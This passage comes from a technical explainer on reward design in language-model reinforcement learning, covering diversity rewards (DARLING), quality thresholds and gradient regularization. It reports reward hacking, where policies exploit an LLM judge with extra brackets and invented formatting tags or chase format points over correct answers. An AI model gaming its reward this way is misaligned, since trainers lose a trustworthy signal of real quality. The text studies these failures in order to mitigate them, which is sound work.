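Much of AutoRule's benefit depended on two details. AutoRule multiplied the share of satisfied rules by 10 so that the reward model's score would not outweigh it, and told the checking model to accept only concise answers. The paper's labels for its two stripped-down versions conflict, but both versions scored between 14.5% and 16.5%, no better than the baselines. A good checklist may therefore have little effect if another reward outweighs it.

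### Repetition in confidence rewards

Repetition is the easiest fault to detect, because a program can count repeated phrases. Lin and colleagues used such a count to keep repetitive speech out of their chosen outputs. Qian's judge removed loops without a count, but it also shortened the essays.

A confidence reward could also combine token certainty with majority voting, rewarding certainty only when an output gives the most common answer. Suppose that of eight answers to the pens question, five end on £6, two end on £8 and one is a loop. The loop would get no reward, however predictable its text, because it never reaches an answer, but the five wrong answers of £6 would get all of it. Combining the two signals can remove repetition, but both come from the policy, so the trainer gets no new evidence about which answer is right, and the policy would continue to narrow towards its first guess.

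### Rewarding different answers

A trainer can counter narrowing directly by rewarding variety. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called DARLING. A trained classifier decides which outputs for a prompt mean the same thing. The trainer then multiplies each output's quality score by the share of the other outputs that differ from it in meaning.

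Suppose the policy writes eight cover letters, and seven are versions of the same good letter with a quality of 0.80. Each of these differs from only one of the other seven letters, so its reward is 0.80 × 1/7, or 0.11. The eighth letter has a quality of 0.75 and differs from all the others, so its reward is the full 0.75. The repeated letter therefore loses its advantage as the policy writes more versions of it. Multiplying quality by difference also gives some protection against nonsense. If the eighth letter were bizarre, with a quality of 0.05, its reward would be 0.05, less than the 0.11 for the good ones. If the trainer added the two scores instead, the bizarre letter's reward would be 1.05 and the good ones' only 0.94.

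| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, starting model | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, starting model | 44.6 | 2.95 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 73.3 | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 80.4 | 4.26 |

The last column shows how many meaningfully different answers a model gives to the same request. Ordinary training cut the smaller model's count by more than half. DARLING restored it and raised the win rate, so a model can improve at chat without its answers becoming less varied. Li, Zhang and colleagues also report higher pass@1 and pass@k on competition mathematics, where the multiplication gives an unusual correct solution more reward than a common one. The main drawback is the classifier, which needs human-labelled examples and may have to compare up to 28 pairs for each group of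 eight outputs.

An LLM judge decided the win rates, and one published example suggests that some padding remained. In it, a user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" in all four attempts. After DARLING training, it names three different shops in four attempts but adds several lines of unrequested explanation each time.

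Multiplication doesn't block every bad answer. In the cover letter example, a bizarre letter with a quality of 0.20 would still earn a higher reward than the seven good ones. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds a quality threshold. For each prompt, a reward model scores five outputs from the starting model, and a new output can earn the diversity reward only if it scores somewhat better than the worst of those five. The method also penalizes excessive length and switching languages, since both can make an answer look different without making it useful.

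During training, the prompt also gives each output a numbered role, so a user can later include the roles to request variety or leave them out for an ordinary answer. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades before training and 40 afterwards. The trained model's prompts included the roles, so part of the variety comes from the prompt. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose by 10.3 points after training.

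### Keeping the policy where the score is reliable

All of these remedies require the trainer to know what is wrong with the score. Ackermann and colleagues propose one that doesn't. They add a penalty on the size of the reward's gradient:

$$\max_\theta\ J(\theta) - \gamma \left\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $J$ is the policy's average reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is large where a small change to the policy would change the reward a lot, so the penalty steers training towards flatter regions.

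The argument for flatness starts from an assumption that similar outputs have similar true quality. If a few extra brackets make a judge's score jump, the jump is probably an error. More exactly, suppose the true rewards of two similar outputs differ by at most $\epsilon$, but a share $P$ of the policy's output pairs are similar and still get scores more than $K$ apart, with $K > \epsilon$. The scorer's loss on preference pairs must then exceed that of a perfect scorer by at least

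$$2\left(\sigma(K) - \sigma(\epsilon)\right)^2 P$$

With $K = 3$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $P = 0.1$, the excess is about 0.02. A flatter region has fewer such pairs, which reduces this source of error. In a summarisation experiment, the gradient, the sharpness of the reward and the reward model's loss did fall together.

The proof treats outputs as points in a continuous space, but text is discrete. The assumption is also doubtful for mathematics, where "£8" and "£6" are nearly the same text but only one is right. A region can also be flat but wrong, and a policy whose answers already fill the length limit may be in such a region, since no small change would increase its reward.

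The table compares Qwen2.5 models trained with no restraint, with a KL penalty and with gradient regularization. The reward-model rows give win rates against reference answers on general instructions, and the other rows give accuracy on GSM8K. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had access to the correct answer.

| Scorer | Model size | Before | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
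|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Rules | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rules | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| LLM judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| LLM judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Gradient regularization did best in every row. Its benefit was largest with the judge, which unrestrained policies exploited by adding extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. It was smaller with rules, where a KL penalty lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 8 points. The method calculates the gradient a second time on the same outputs, which lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds, so total time rose by about 1%.

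The comparison with the KL penalty is fairest for the reward model, where the researchers tuned the strength of both methods. They tuned neither on the mathematics tasks. The rule-based result may also be partly due to poorly balanced rewards. A correct answer earned up to 2 points and the format checks up to 3, and without restraint the policy concentrated on format. Reducing the format reward, or giving it only for correct answers, might have helped as much.

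Regularization slowed one kind of narrowing on the harder MATH problems. In categories where the starting model was right less than 20% of the time, accuracy without regularization rose from 11.7% to 15.2% after 250 updates, then fell to 14.3% by update 1,000. With regularization, it reached 16.2%. The researchers did not measure repetition or the variety of answers.

The table also shows that regularization did not fully make up for a faulty score. Judge training with regularization was still 8 points behind rule-based training for the larger model and 15 behind for the smaller one. Gradient regularization steers the policy away from some of the judge's errors but does not correct them. KL penalties and lower learning rates only restrict how far or how fast the policy moves, so they limit the damage from unknown faults but can also reduce the gains.

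Only a change to the score alters which outputs training favours in the long run. Such changes include rewarding brevity only in correct answers, adding a reliable check to a judge, and multiplying a quality score by a variety score. Rescaling the rewards also works when one far outweighs another, but it can't fix a flaw they share.
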